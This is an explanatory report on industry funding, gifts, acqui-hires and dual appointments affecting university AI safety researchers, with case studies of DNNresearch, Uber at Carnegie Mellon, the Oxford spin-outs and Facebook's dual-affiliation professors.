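# Industry Ties, Gifts and Dual Appointments in University AI Safety Research

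## The kinds of tie between professors and AI companies, and what is disputed

University researchers who study the safety of artificial intelligence (AI) often have ties to the companies that build it. A company may give money to a professor's laboratory, employ the professor part-time, or let the laboratory test a model before release. Many of these companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, are frontier labs, which train the most capable general AI models. Critics argue that the ties distort what the public learns about the risks of AI. Defenders reply that much safety research needs models, computing power and data that companies have and universities lack.

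### How universities employ and fund professors

A university pays a professor a salary for teaching, research and a share of the administrative work. After a trial period of several years, it may grant tenure, a permanent post that it can end only for serious cause. Tenure does not fund research, so professors raise that money themselves from government agencies, foundations and companies, and spend it on doctoral students, equipment and computing. The university usually adds a charge for overhead, which covers costs such as buildings and administration that it cannot assign to one project.

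Universities promote professors largely on their published work, which in laboratory sciences depends on money and students. Company money matters even to tenured professors, who would keep their salaries if they lost a funder but might lose most of their laboratories.

### What AI safety research needs

AI safety research is the study of how AI systems can cause harm and how to prevent it. The Stanford Center for AI Safety's *Executive Overview* (2026) describes a mission of research, education and policy aimed at making AI systems safe and trustworthy. An older prospectus from the centre lists fairness, explainable AI and the diagnosis and repair of faulty systems among its topics. Researchers elsewhere test whether users can trick a chatbot into giving dangerous instructions, or try to work out why a model gave a particular answer from its internal calculations.

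How much help AI safety researchers need from a company depends on the question they are studying. Anyone can type prompts into a public chatbot and record the answers. Finding out why the model gave those answers usually requires its weights, the numbers set during training, and testing a remedy may require computing power to retrain the model. Researchers need early access to a model to warn of problems before its release, and they may need the company's usage records to study its effects on the public. Some developers publish their models' weights, which reduces this dependence, but findings about those models may not hold for more capable ones that stay private.

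### Nine kinds of tie

A gift is company money for which the university owes no contractual deliverable. The University of California's *Classification of Gifts and Sponsored Awards* (2022) adds that the giver must have a charitable motive and must not keep control of the money. The giver may still name a field of work and ask for a short report. UIDP, a body that brings universities and companies together, advises in *Contract Accord 11* that a gift suits a company that is content with a general description of the research and needs no defined work, deliverables or budget.

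Under a sponsored research agreement, unlike a gift, the company pays for stated work, and a contract sets the terms for results, patents and publication. What the company calls the payment does not determine its classification. At the University of California, money always counts as a sponsored award if the work involves testing the funder's proprietary software. This rule appears to cover a common arrangement in AI safety, in which a frontier AI company pays a university laboratory to evaluate the company's own model, so the company could not classify that money as a gift. Gifts often carry lower overhead than sponsored awards, and the university forbids its staff to mislabel money to avoid the charge.

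In an affiliate programme, companies pay a yearly membership fee for contact with a laboratory, its students and its results. According to Stanford's *Industrial Affiliate Programs FAQs*, members receive no intellectual property rights, whereas a company that sponsors research typically gets an option to license inventions. Under its 2024 terms, the Stanford Center for AI Safety charged $100,000 or $300,000 a year, and members at the higher level could help to define research and join the advisory board. According to the centre's *Industry Affiliates Program*, the top tier still costs $300,000, and a member can send a visiting scholar for a further $75,000. The centre promises to share the results with the public, and Stanford bars secrecy in research and leaves the choice of topics and methods to its faculty. A member company therefore cannot keep a finding secret, though it may have influenced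 which projects the centre took up.

The next three ties benefit the professor personally. Consulting is paid advice to a company. Equity is ownership, through shares or options to buy them. A board seat gives the professor a vote on how the company is run, with or without pay. These categories overlap. For example, a 2009 disclosure form at Stanford counted paid board seats as consulting and stock options as payment.

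A concurrent appointment, also called a dual appointment or dual affiliation, is a paid company post that a professor holds alongside a university post. During a leave of absence, the professor works elsewhere and keeps the right to return. Model access, often provided through a researcher access programme, lets outside researchers use a model or gives them credits to pay for it, on terms the company writes.

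| Tie | What the academic gets | What the company can require | Who normally hears of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gift | Money for a broad area of work | Acknowledgement, a summary of the work and the spending | The university's fundraising office |
| Sponsored research agreement | Money for a stated project | The agreed work, reports, early sight of papers, often a licence option | The university's contracts office, which signs |
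| Affiliate programme | A share of pooled fees for the laboratory | Contact with staff and students, sometimes a voice in projects | The contracts office and the dean |
| Consulting | A personal fee or shares | Advice and confidentiality | The department head or dean |
| Equity | Shares or options that gain value if the company does well | Nothing through the shares alone | The university, where the research could affect the company |
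| Board seat | A vote on company decisions, sometimes pay | Loyalty to the company and confidentiality | The university, and often the public |
| Concurrent appointment | A second salary, colleagues, computing power | Work on company projects, confidentiality, approval of papers | The dean or provost, who must usually agree |
| Leave of absence | A full-time company job and a way back | What it requires of any employee | The department and dean, who grant the leave |
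| Model access | Free, early or deeper use of a model | Compliance with its terms, sometimes confidentiality | Sometimes nobody, unless the university must sign |

Most of the people in the last column work for the university, and what they learn might not be shared outside it. The University of Iowa's *The Principle of Conflict of Commitment* requires staff to tell their head of department about outside work that could interfere with their duties, and the university keeps the record confidential in their personnel file. It also exempts work that faculty do during unpaid leave. Readers of a paper depend on its competing-interests statement, and journals and conferences differ in what they ask authors to declare there.

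### Conflict of interest and conflict of commitment

A conflict of interest is a financial or personal stake that could bias a researcher's professional judgement, or could reasonably seem to. A conflict of commitment arises when outside work takes time or loyalty that the professor owes to the university, whether or not it biases any result. The University of South Carolina gives the example of a professor of religious studies who is also the pastor of a local church. The church work could take attention owed to students and colleagues, even if it gives no reason to suspect the professor's research.

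A professor can also have a conflict of interest without a conflict of commitment, for example by owning shares in a company and testing that company's model. Owning the shares takes no time away from university work. A concurrent appointment at a frontier lab can create both conflicts.

Limits on consulting time address conflicts of commitment. Stanford's *Consulting and Other Outside Professional Activities by Members of the Academic Council* allows full-time faculty to consult for at most 13 days a quarter, roughly one day a week. According to Stanford's *COI* overview, a conflict of commitment also exists when a full-time professor's primary professional loyalty lies outside the university. The University of Oregon's *Conflicts of Commitment* counts non-disclosure agreements as conflicts when they clash with an employee's duties or reporting obligations, which matters when a company shares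 an unreleased model in confidence.

These limits don't address a professor's stake in the result. Universities handle that through disclosure and steps such as removing the professor from a decision. Fort Hays State University, for example, requires employees to report consulting, significant financial interests and outside jobs where their research could affect the outside organization. These reports are not accusations. Stanford's *Tips for Managing Your Outside Professional Activities To Avoid Conflicts of Commitment* states that a conflict of interest depends on the situation and not on the person's character.

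### The argument from independence

The case against close ties draws on the history of other industries. In *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research*, Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues (2025) note that tobacco and asbestos companies concealed research on the harms of their products for decades, and they expect similar conduct from technology companies. Most of their technology cases concern social media, so their argument applies to AI safety partly by analogy.

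**Choice of topic.** A company can choose which questions to fund. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) argues that technology companies' incentives can affect which questions a field thinks worth pursuing and which answers lead to grants and tenure. According to *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), corporate AI research concentrates on the period before release, on testing and on alignment (making a model behave as its developers intend), and gives less attention to problems that appear in use, such as bias. Professors with company money may plausibly drift toward the same topics, but this evidence covers only what companies themselves study.

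Research on a topic that suits its funder can still be sound. Bak-Coleman and colleagues give the example of Coca-Cola funding research on the link between inactivity and obesity. The link may be real, but focusing on it draws attention away from sugar.

A company can also choose which researchers to support and let them set their own questions. If it picks people whose methods already tend to favour it, the findings can benefit the company without anyone changing a result. This is called industrial selection and is explained more fully below.

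**Control over publication.** In its guidance on research agreements, the National Academies says university researchers must be free to publish, but notes that sponsors usually obtain the right to review manuscripts first. Such a review can protect trade secrets or patents, but it also gives the company early notice of bad news. Terms of access can restrict research more than a review clause does. According to Bak-Coleman and colleagues, social media companies typically make researchers delete any post the company has removed, which protects privacy but leads studies to underestimate how much harmful content there was. Companies can also end access. X, formerly Twitter, told some researchers to delete their data or pay $42,000 a month.

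**Loyalty.** A professor may soften a criticism out of gratitude, friendship, a financial stake or the hope of a job. This route is the hardest to observe because the researcher may not notice it either. The longest record comes from medicine, where company-sponsored trials favour the sponsor more often than independent ones do. Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto (2023), in *Epistemic diversity and industrial selection bias*, point out that the reviews that found this also rate the sponsored trials at least as high on the usual checks of quality. Fraud and sloppy work therefore cannot explain most of the difference. It could come from how researchers design and interpret studies, which results they publish, or whom companies fund.

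Readers can account for an author's loyalty to a company only if they know about the tie. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) examined an article calling for more evidence in AI policy and found that five of its seventeen authors, including a vice president at Meta, had company affiliations that the article did not disclose. The omission does not make the article's argument wrong, but it kept readers from considering those ties when judging it.

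### Industrial selection

Industry scientists often resent the suggestion that their pay affects their findings, and say they have the same training and integrity as everyone else. Holman and Bruner (2017) accept this in *Experimentation by Industrial Selection*, but argue that a field can still become biased if researchers use different methods, the field rewards productive people, and a company can choose whom to fund.

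Suppose ten groups each complete ten studies on whether chatbots harm their users. Five groups follow users for a year and find harm in 60% of their studies. The other five run one-hour experiments and find harm in 20%, so 40 of the 100 studies report harm. A company then funds the one-hour groups, which double their output. The year-long groups still report harm in 30 of 50 studies, and the one-hour groups now report it in 20 of 100. The overall share falls from 40% to 33%, even though no researcher cheated or changed a method or an opinion.

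The effect can then grow. If new professors learn their methods from existing groups in proportion to how much those groups publish, a newcomer's chance of learning the one-hour method rises from one in two to two in three. A public funder that means only to reward merit can make things worse by giving money for fifty more studies to the most productive groups.

| Situation | Year-long studies | One-hour studies | Share reporting harm |
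|---|---|---|---|
| No company money | 50 | 50 | 40% |
| Company doubles the one-hour groups | 50 | 100 | 33% |
| Public funder then backs the most productive groups | 50 | 150 | 30% |
| Public funder instead treats all ten groups equally | 75 | 125 | 35% |

Holman and Bruner's own example comes from heart medicine. In the late 1970s cardiologists disagreed about drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats. Bernard Lown's group at Harvard was cautious and judged the drugs by whether patients survived, which took years to establish. Joel Morganroth and Robert Winkle measured whether the drugs made the heartbeat regular, which took days or weeks and cost far less.

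Drug companies funded researchers who used the quick measure. When Winkle found signs of deadly side effects and began more rigorous studies, the companies cancelled his contracts. Morganroth held the same views before and after he took industry money. He published prolifically and advised the regulator, and his measure became the standard. In 1989 a large randomised trial showed that the drugs raised the risk of death. By one estimate, they killed at least tens of thousands of people.

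To rule out unconscious bias, Holman and Bruner also built a simulation in which money cannot affect anyone's judgement. Twenty simulated researchers compare two treatments, one that works in 50% of cases and one that works in 45%. Each uses a method that may be biased towards either treatment. They share results and update their beliefs by the rules of probability, and newcomers copy the methods of productive colleagues. A company funds extra trials for any researcher whose method makes the worse treatment look good enough. Even modest company funding made the community less likely to settle on the better treatment. Public funding for the most productive researchers worsened the problem, but ignoring company-funded work when judging productivity reduced it.

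Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto object that no company knows in advance which methods will favour it. In their model, the company learns by trial and error and still disrupts the consensus. They also doubt that a public funder could ignore company-funded work, since researchers often fail to disclose the funding. They propose instead allocating some funding by lottery among sound proposals, which weakened the company's influence in their simulations. They did not compare this with merit-based funding in the same model.

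Both simulations assume that the company's favoured conclusion is false. In the chatbot example, if the one-hour method were more accurate, the company's money would have improved the literature. Selection requires researchers to use different methods, and AI safety researchers do, but a simulation cannot show that companies have selected in this way.

### The argument from access

One argument for ties is that they can give professors access to models before release. Industry produced 90% of notable AI models in 2024, according to *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*. A professor who refuses all dealings with companies can still study public products and open models, but may not learn of a flaw in the most capable systems until millions of people are using them.

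Computing power also limits academic research. In 2021 the US government allocated $1.5 billion to non-defence academic research on AI, and Google spent as much on DeepMind alone. An academic may need a company's systems to test whether a safety method works at the scale of a commercial product. Computing credits from companies can also let a small laboratory do work that would otherwise go to a few rich universities.

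Companies also have data on what users ask, how often safeguards fail and what happens afterwards. Even Bak-Coleman and colleagues, who are severe critics, reject a complete separation, because collaboration can give researchers data they would not otherwise see.

The last benefit is influence on what companies do. A professor who works with engineers can press for a safeguard before a product ships, while a paper may reach them only afterward. Bak-Coleman and colleagues accept that collaboration carries academic findings into products. But outsiders can rarely check claims of private influence, because the decisions are confidential, and a respected academic's presence may improve the company's reputation whether or not anyone took the advice.

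Both arguments rest on the premise that companies control what researchers need. They differ on whether academics should accept that control and negotiate good terms, or press governments to loosen it. Bak-Coleman and colleagues favour legal rights to data, with independent boards deciding who gets access. They suggest that researchers who collaborate with companies in the meantime ask whether the company will see the results first and can then decide whether the project continues.

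## Companies that bought or hired whole university groups: DNNresearch and Uber at Carnegie Mellon

In an acqui-hire, a company buys a small firm or hires a whole group mainly to get its people. In 2013 Google bought DNNresearch, which a Toronto professor had set up with two of his students. In 2015 Uber hired about 40 people from a robotics centre at Carnegie Mellon University. Neither group worked mainly on AI safety, but both cases show how much a university can lose to a company at once and what it can expect in return.

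### The sale of DNNresearch

Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, worked for many years on neural networks, programs that learn from examples by adjusting many internal connections. Many researchers thought the approach was a dead end. In 2012 Hinton and two graduate students, Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever, published a network that recognised objects in photographs with far fewer errors than earlier systems on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures that researchers used to compare such programs.

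Baidu, the Chinese search company, offered Hinton $12 million for the rights to his work, according to Technology Times. In *The Secret Auction That Set Off the Race for AI Supremacy*, the journalist Metz (2021) writes that Hinton and his students then formed a firm because they realised that large companies would pay much more to buy one than to hire a few academics. They called it DNNresearch, after the deep neural networks they worked on. It had three employees and no products. A Toronto lawyer told Hinton that he could hire a professional negotiator, who might anger the buyers, or hold an auction.

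Hinton chose to hold an auction and ran it in December 2012 from a hotel room at Lake Tahoe, taking bids by email. The bidders were Google, Microsoft, Baidu and DeepMind, then a two-year-old London start-up. According to Coinlive, bidding opened at $12 million and rose in steps of at least $1 million. Google won. BestHub's *How Baidu Almost Snagged Hinton*, which draws on Metz's book about the period, puts the price at $44 million. Google did not disclose what it paid, so that figure comes from journalism.

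*Google acquires U of T neural networks company* (University of Toronto, 2013) reports that the university's Innovations and Partnerships Office helped DNNresearch complete its sale to Google. The announcement doesn't mention the university receiving a share of the price. Krizhevsky and Sutskever moved to Google. Hinton divided his time between his university research and Google, where he would work in the Toronto office and spend several months a year at the California headquarters.

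Google also agreed to support Hinton's remaining graduate students, and the university said that academic freedom would protect their choice of research. The two sides kept the financial terms private, so outsiders had to trust that this protection would hold. Google had given Hinton's group $600,000 for further work on neural networks shortly before the sale, so within a few months it had funded the group, bought its start-up and become its professor's second employer.

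Google's appeal to Hinton included computing power as well as money. Peter Norvig, a research director at Google, told MIT Technology Review that the company had asked Hinton whether he would like to run models 100 times bigger than anyone else's. This is an early example of a company using access to computing power as an argument for joining it.

Hinton left Google in 2023. He said publicly that he wanted to talk about the dangers of AI without considering how this affected Google, and that the company had acted responsibly. He did not accuse Google of censoring him, and the restraint he described came from his own loyalty to his employer. A disclosure form would have recorded his job but not what he had held back.

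### Uber and the National Robotics Engineering Center

Carnegie Mellon set up its National Robotics Engineering Center in the mid-1990s, with a $2.5 million NASA grant, to turn federally funded research into working machines. According to Carnegie Mellon's *How CMU Built a World-Leading Robotics Ecosystem*, John Deere and Caterpillar equipment uses technology the centre developed. The centre depended on contracts from government agencies and companies, and therefore on the senior researchers who won and led them.

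On 2 February 2015 Uber and Carnegie Mellon University (2015) announced a partnership. Uber would open an Advanced Technologies Center near the campus, and its engineers would work with the university's staff and students on mapping, vehicle safety and self-driving technology. Uber also promised to fund professorships and graduate fellowships.

Over the next few months Uber hired staff from the robotics centre for its own new centre. The *Wall Street Journal* counted six principal investigators (the researchers who lead funded projects) and 34 engineers, as reported in Kell (2015). The robotics centre's director also left. One researcher told the newspaper that Uber had offered some scientists hundreds of thousands of dollars, as reported in Fortune (2015).

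Reports differ on how many people left Carnegie Mellon for Uber. Futurism's *Uber gutted Carnegie Mellon's top robotics lab to build self-driving cars* put the number at about 50, a third of the staff. Other reports said Uber took 40 people out of 100, a proportion the law professor Ryan Calo called "rather dramatic" in Stanford CIS's *Uber's AI Hub in Pittsburgh Gutted a University Lab*. Reuters, in Fortune's *One Year After Announcing Pact, the Uber-Carnegie Mellon Partnership Is Stalled* (2016), also counted 40: four faculty members and 36 researchers and technicians.

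The university's figures suggest a smaller share. Fontaine reports in *CMU robotics center rebuilding staff after 'Uber crisis'* that the centre had about 140 staff before the hiring, so a loss of 40 would be 29%. A year later it had about 100, after hiring ten people in six months. This implies a low point of about 90 and a total loss of about 50, though all these numbers are rounded and some people may have left for other employers.

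Higher Ed Dive, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported in 2015 that the centre had lost more than $10 million in research funding. The Robot Report wrote that $13 million in contracts, as well as federal grants, lacked senior staff to oversee them. The second claim is weaker because money for a contract without a leader is at risk but not yet lost.

Carnegie Mellon's later figures broadly support both reports. According to Reuters, the centre's project revenue averaged $27 million a year in fiscal years 2011 to 2015, and was projected to fall to $14 million the next year and partly recover to $17 million the year after. Andrew Moore, the dean of computer science, told Fontaine that contracts fell from $25–27 million to $17–18 million. The fall was nearly half by Reuters's figures and about a third by Moore's. The two reports may have assigned the $17 million to different years.

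Moore said that the centre had not abandoned any research. Herman Herman, who became its director after the departures, told Motherboard that it had cancelled two projects, delivering the work it had promised but not continuing beyond that. He said that a project that loses 90% of its team is hard to keep going, while one that loses two people out of ten can recover quickly. Many of the centre's defence projects were in the second group. General Motors, which had worked with the university on self-driving technology since 2000, told TribLIVE's *Carnegie Mellon not worried as Uber hires away 40 from robotics center* that the departures would not affect its recently renewed agreement.

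Both Moore and Herman had reason to reassure funders and new recruits, so their accounts may understate the damage. But Motherboard's description of entire projects folding goes further than what the director confirmed.

In February 2015, before newspapers reported the departures, Uber promised Carnegie Mellon professorships and fellowships. In September it gave the university $5.5 million. Walters (2015), in *Carnegie Mellon Receives $5.5M Gift from Uber for Professorship and Graduate Fellowships*, says that the money would pay for one professorship and three fellowships in robotics. Some faculty members told Reuters that they saw the gift as an attempt to make amends, and Herman thought that Uber had realised the effect of its hiring and wanted to do right by the university. The hiring may have affected the size of the gift, but it cannot explain why Uber made the February promise.

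Raj Rajkumar, a professor of engineering at Carnegie Mellon, suggested a more practical motive. The university was Uber's best source of new employees, so the company had good reason to stay on friendly terms with it. His explanation fits what Uber paid for, since fellowships support the doctoral students a robotics company would later want to hire.

The gift did little for the centre that had lost its staff. On either account of the contracts, $5.5 million was less than the fall in a single year's revenue, and it went to a professor and students instead of the engineers who did contract work. After a year, the partnership had produced no joint project. Uber had meanwhile made a more ordinary agreement with the University of Arizona to pay for research on mapping and vehicle safety. A dean there told Reuters that the research was under way, and that Uber had made no gift and had hired none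 of his college's staff.

**Recovery.** By early 2016 the centre had won four new federal contracts worth more than $11 million over three years. The largest, from the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, was for wheels that change into tracks on rough ground. Herman later told Motherboard that the centre had about 115 staff and that the publicity had brought in companies that had not known it existed. The centre's 2020 budget was $35 million, which suggests that it had more than made up the loss, although budget and contract revenue are different measures. Fontaine reports that the Robotics Institute, which includes the centre, expanded its master's programmes by a third, partly in response to the departures.

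Some academics thought the press had misread the episode. Le Goues (2015), in *Industry vs. Academia, or, the Grey Lady Misses the Point*, accepted that the *New York Times* had the facts more or less right, but objected to how it treated an event that was both foreseeable and unusual. Staff at the centre had already been looking at private employers, and their work was closer to product engineering than most university research. Few AI laboratories have 140 staff who depend on contracts, so the numbers from Pittsburgh are a poor guide to what would happen to a group with one professor and eight doctoral students.

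Uber sold its self-driving division in December 2020 to Aurora, another self-driving vehicle developer (Aurora, 2020). As part of the deal, Uber invested $400 million in Aurora, and Uber's chief executive joined Aurora's board. *Uber sells self-driving vehicle unit to Aurora* (Chapman and Hull, 2020) reports that this gave Uber 26% of a company worth $10 billion. *Uber sells autonomous car division to Aurora Technologies* (Silicon Republic, 2020) puts the division's value at $4 billion, down from $7.25 billion a year earlier.

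The sale did not return the researchers to the university. However, a consultants' report that the centre published for its 25th year found that more than half of its former staff had stayed in the Pittsburgh region, according to Technical.ly. The report lists about 20 active companies founded by former staff, including Aurora. The centre has an interest in showing its economic value, and the university does not necessarily share in the region's gains, but former colleagues nearby can still become partners, hire graduates or provide contracts.

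### Google DeepMind and the Oxford spin-outs

Google bought DeepMind early in 2014. That October it bought two start-ups founded by Oxford researchers and used the purchase to set up a partnership with the University of Oxford. Dark Blue Labs worked on getting computers to understand human language, and Vision Factory on recognising objects in images. Google did not disclose the price, but Robohub cites a *Financial Times* estimate of $50 million for the pair.

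Three of the seven founders were professors: Phil Blunsom and Nando de Freitas at Dark Blue Labs and Andrew Zisserman at Vision Factory. According to ITPro's *Google snaps up two companies in artificial intelligence push*, all three kept joint appointments and still spent part of their time at Oxford. The other four founders joined DeepMind fully.

Google also made a seven-figure contribution to the university, to be shared by the departments of computer science and engineering science, according to *Professor Blunsom part of collaboration with Google DeepMind* (St Hugh's College, Oxford). Space Daily's *Google teams with Oxford to teach machines to think* (2014) lists student internships, joint lectures and workshops among the plans. Internships give students experience and pay, and let the company assess possible recruits before other employers do.

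### What the universities lost and received

| University | Who moved to the company | Who kept a university post | What the university received |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toronto | Krizhevsky and Sutskever | Hinton, part-time | A $600,000 gift before the sale; support for Hinton's students, amount undisclosed |
| Carnegie Mellon | About 40 to 50 of the robotics centre's 140 staff | None reported | $5.5 million for a professorship and three fellowships |
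| Oxford | Four founders of the two start-ups | Three professors, part-time | A seven-figure sum for two departments, with internships and joint teaching |

Toronto and Oxford kept their professors because Google accepted concurrent appointments. Those who left entirely were younger, and universities expect most graduate students to leave when they finish. Some might otherwise have become professors elsewhere, which would be a loss to academic research as a whole more than to Toronto or Oxford. Carnegie Mellon lost experienced staff in the middle of funded projects, so its losses quickly appeared in its accounts.

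The payments from companies are easier to count than the universities' losses. Nobody has published a figure for the teaching and supervision that Hinton did not do while he was at Google, or for the papers that the Pittsburgh engineers would otherwise have written. The best evidence on such delayed effects comes from departures of individual professors. *Measurement in AI Policy* (2020) summarises a study by Gofman and Jin, which found that fewer of a university's later students founded AI companies after these departures.

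There is no evidence in any of the three cases that the company changed a university researcher's findings. The deals affected independence less directly, because the Toronto and Oxford professors now worked for Google, whose products their students might want to criticise, and Google funded some of those students.

### Hiring the staff without buying the firm

Large companies have since found a way to hire a start-up's founders and chosen staff without buying the start-up. They pay it for a licence to use its technology, and it continues to exist, usually with new leaders.

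In August 2024 Amazon made such a deal with Covariant, which developed AI for warehouse robots. One of its founders was Pieter Abbeel, a professor at the University of California, Berkeley. Amazon hired Abbeel, his co-founders Peter Chen and Rocky Duan, and about a quarter of Covariant's employees. It also received a non-exclusive licence to Covariant's models. According to *Amazon Boosted by Covariant*, Covariant's chief operating officer took over as its leader. Covariant had hundreds of robots in use, while Amazon had more than 750,000, so Abbeel and his colleagues could test their work on a far larger scale.

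Berkeley's position differed from Carnegie Mellon's because most of the people Amazon hired already worked for a company. The university had less to lose in 2024 than it might have lost when its researchers first left to join the start-up.

Google DeepMind made a similar agreement with Contextual AI in May 2026. A source told Reuters that Alphabet, Google's parent company, had paid $80–90 million and would hire more than 20 researchers, including the chief executive (CNA, *Google DeepMind hires staff from Contextual AI in licensing deal, source says*).

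These deals do not require a review by the US antitrust authorities, because the buyer takes no controlling stake. In March 2026 Omeed Assefi, the acting head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, called efforts to avoid scrutiny in this way a "red flag". Britain's Competition and Markets Authority has gone further, investigating Microsoft's hiring of staff from the AI start-up Inflection and treating it as a merger (*Startup Acquisitions*, 2023).

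*Startup Acquisitions* mainly studies talent hoarding, in which a company hires people partly to keep them from its rivals. Its economic model suggests that hoarding is most likely when one company recognises a strong team before its competitors do. DNNresearch, by contrast, had four bidders who knew what the group could do and competed on price. A university group that has not yet attracted such attention has less bargaining power and may accept a first offer far below what an auction would bring.

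Antitrust reviews would protect universities only indirectly, because they examine competition between companies, not the loss of teachers or research. A university could protect itself better by agreeing on terms before its researchers start a company, such as a share of the equity, a limit on time away and continued funding for the students who remain. Even equity may be worth little after a licensing deal, because the university would own shares in a company whose founders had left.

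## Professors who work for a lab and keep their university post

When Google bought Geoffrey Hinton's firm in 2013, it let him keep a part-time post at the University of Toronto. Facebook, now Meta, made a similar arrangement with a professor in New York the same year. It later hired professors in several countries on the same model, which it called dual affiliation. By 2018 computer scientists were publicly arguing about whether one person could serve a university and a company at once.

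### Facebook's terms

Facebook first approached Yann LeCun, a professor at New York University (NYU), for advice on deep learning, the branch of AI that uses neural networks with many layers. LeCun had developed an influential network for recognising images and founded NYU's data science centre. In an interview with the NYU Center for Data Science, he recalled telling Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, that he would not leave NYU or New York. Facebook agreed, and LeCun became director of its new AI laboratory, with an office near the university. He kept his teaching, students and postdocs.

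He gave up the directorship of the data science centre. He also expected his university group to work more on principles and less on applications, since he could now lead some projects at Facebook that suited a company better. He described this as his own decision, and it was a reasonable division of labour. But it is also an early example of a company post changing what a professor studied at the university without anyone at the company having to ask.

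In July 2018, Facebook (2018) named 13 professors at ten universities who split their time between the company and their university. They included Joelle Pineau of McGill University, Jitendra Malik of the University of California, Berkeley, and Jessica Hodgins of Carnegie Mellon. The professors were a small part of Facebook's AI research group, which had about 170 people at the time, but Malik and Hodgins each led one of its laboratories.

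LeCun told the Pittsburgh Post-Gazette (2018) that professors usually spent 20, 50 or 80 percent of their time on company work. Axios' *A feud atop AI's commanding heights* (2018) reported that he spent 80 percent of his own time at Facebook. Facebook did not disclose how Hodgins and her colleague Abhinav Gupta would divide their time or what it would pay them.

LeCun said that Facebook published its AI research openly and did not usually seek patents on it. Where company and university work overlapped, he said, an agreement let the university do essentially what it liked with the intellectual property. He told GeekWire that Facebook never used its patents to stop other people from using a technology. These statements do not establish who legally owned the results, and they come from the company's chief AI scientist, not from the contracts.

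Facebook also gave money to the universities it had hired from. It promised them "millions" and said this would let professors spend less time raising funds and more time with their students. It planned to fund several doctoral students of Andrea Vedaldi, an Oxford professor who joined its London office. In France it raised the number of doctoral students it hosted from 15 to 40. Some of the students it supported would work with Facebook's researchers, and others would work under their own professors on topics of interest to Facebook.

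A student could have a supervisor who worked for Facebook, a scholarship from Facebook and a topic that interested Facebook. Any one of these ties alone would leave the student some room to take up a question the company disliked. A student with all three would have to find new funding and perhaps a new supervisor to do so.

### The "two masters" objection

Ben Recht, a computer science professor at Berkeley, and two other professors argued against dual affiliation in a 2018 blog post, "You Cannot Serve Two Masters". According to Axios's summary, they argued that the model harms students and hobbles research and innovation. Both charges rest on the premise in the title, that a university and a company want different things from the same person.

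LeCun denied that premise when he defended dual appointments in a blog post and in interviews that summer. He argued that professors bring useful experience back from industry, and that companies help turn their ideas into working technology. He said universities already accept part-time outside work by professors of medicine, law and business. According to Brackett's *Facebook opens A.I. research labs in Seattle and Pittsburgh*, he also contrasted Facebook with unnamed companies that hired large numbers of professors full-time and bound them to secrecy.

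The comparison with medicine supports LeCun's case less than it seems to. A professor of surgery who operates in a teaching hospital can have students in the room, so the outside work also trains them. Doctoral students in computer science can share in a professor's company work only if the company lets them in. Facebook often did, but another company might not. Medicine's record with company-sponsored trials also counts against using it as a model.

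### Students and colleagues

The main argument that dual appointments harm students is that they leave professors too little time for supervision. If a professor meets each of eight doctoral students for an hour a week, the meetings take about one working day. An 80% company post leaves only one day a week for the university, and that day must also cover lectures, marking and committees.

Facebook replied that its money would free professors from writing grant proposals. For a professor who spends one day a week at the company, that might make up for most of the lost time, but it could not make up for four lost days unless the professor had previously spent almost the whole week raising money. The objection is therefore much stronger against an 80% post than against a 20% post, which takes about as much time as the consulting that Stanford already allows its full-time faculty. Oren Etzioni,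 who then ran the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, proposed a 50–50 split as a compromise.

In an interview in RSIP Vision's *ECCV 2020 Daily* (2020), a computer vision professor said that company posts in the field caused "quiet frustration" among faculty in other areas, who did a disproportionate share of the university's administrative work. The professor thought the arrangement was positive overall and welcomed company help for academic research, but said the temptation of such large sums was unprecedented in the field.

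Some professors feared a general shortage of teachers. According to Brackett, Dan Weld of the University of Washington told the *New York Times* that the companies were "eating the seed corn". Ed Lazowska, also at Washington, told Axios that the hiring was a tragedy of the commons, in which each company gains by hiring a professor but all of them lose when nobody is left to train new researchers.

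LeCun agreed that companies needed universities to keep teaching. Vanian (2018), in *Facebook's Pursuit of AI Smarts Leads It to Opening New Research Labs*, quotes him as saying it would be "stupid" for Facebook to "kill the pipeline" of future employees. He said Facebook therefore hired only one or two people from each university.

A limit on one company's hiring does not solve Lazowska's problem, because other companies hire from the same departments. Five companies that each took two professors from a department would take ten. The two examples of joint employment in UIDP's *Joint Faculty Employment Between Companies and Universities* (2020) are both at the University of Washington, one with Facebook and one with Google. Facebook's hiring alone could also exceed the limit LeCun described. Carnegie Mellon University said in its 2018 statement on Hodgins and Gupta that a third professor,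 Yaser Sheikh, had divided his time between the campus and Facebook since 2015, though he worked in a different Facebook laboratory.

LeCun was right, at least in numbers, that the supply of new researchers would survive. Sternlicht (2025), in *AI companies are throwing big money at newly minted PhDs*, reports that American universities awarded 4,854 doctorates in AI-related fields according to 2022 data, about 20% more than in 2014. But 70% of 2023 doctoral graduates in these fields went to companies, compared with 20% two decades earlier. Most of that shift has little to do with dual affiliation, since more than half of new AI PhDs were already choosing industry in 2018, according to Axios.

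### Whether the professors would have left anyway

Universities usually judge a split post by what would happen if they refused it. Keeping a professor for one day a week is worthwhile if they would otherwise resign. If they would otherwise have stayed full-time, the university gives up four days of their work each week and gets only the company's money and goodwill in return.

Suppose a department thinks there is a 60% chance that a professor will leave if it refuses to let them work part-time for a company. If it refuses, it can expect to keep two days a week of the professor's time, which is 40% of five days. If the company post takes 50% of the week, agreeing keeps two and a half days, so the department should agree. If the post takes 80%, agreeing keeps only one day, so on time alone the department should refuse. In general, agreeing keeps more of the professor's time when the chance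 of departure is higher than the company's share of the week.

| Company's share of the week | Days left for the university | Chance of full departure above which the university gains time by agreeing |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4 | 20% |
| 50% | 2.5 | 50% |
| 80% | 1 | 80% |

This leaves out money, reputation and the chance that a professor who leaves will come back. It also treats the chance of departure as fixed, although the professor can raise it by mentioning another offer. Still, it shows why an 80% post is hard to justify as a way of keeping a professor unless the university is almost sure to lose them otherwise.

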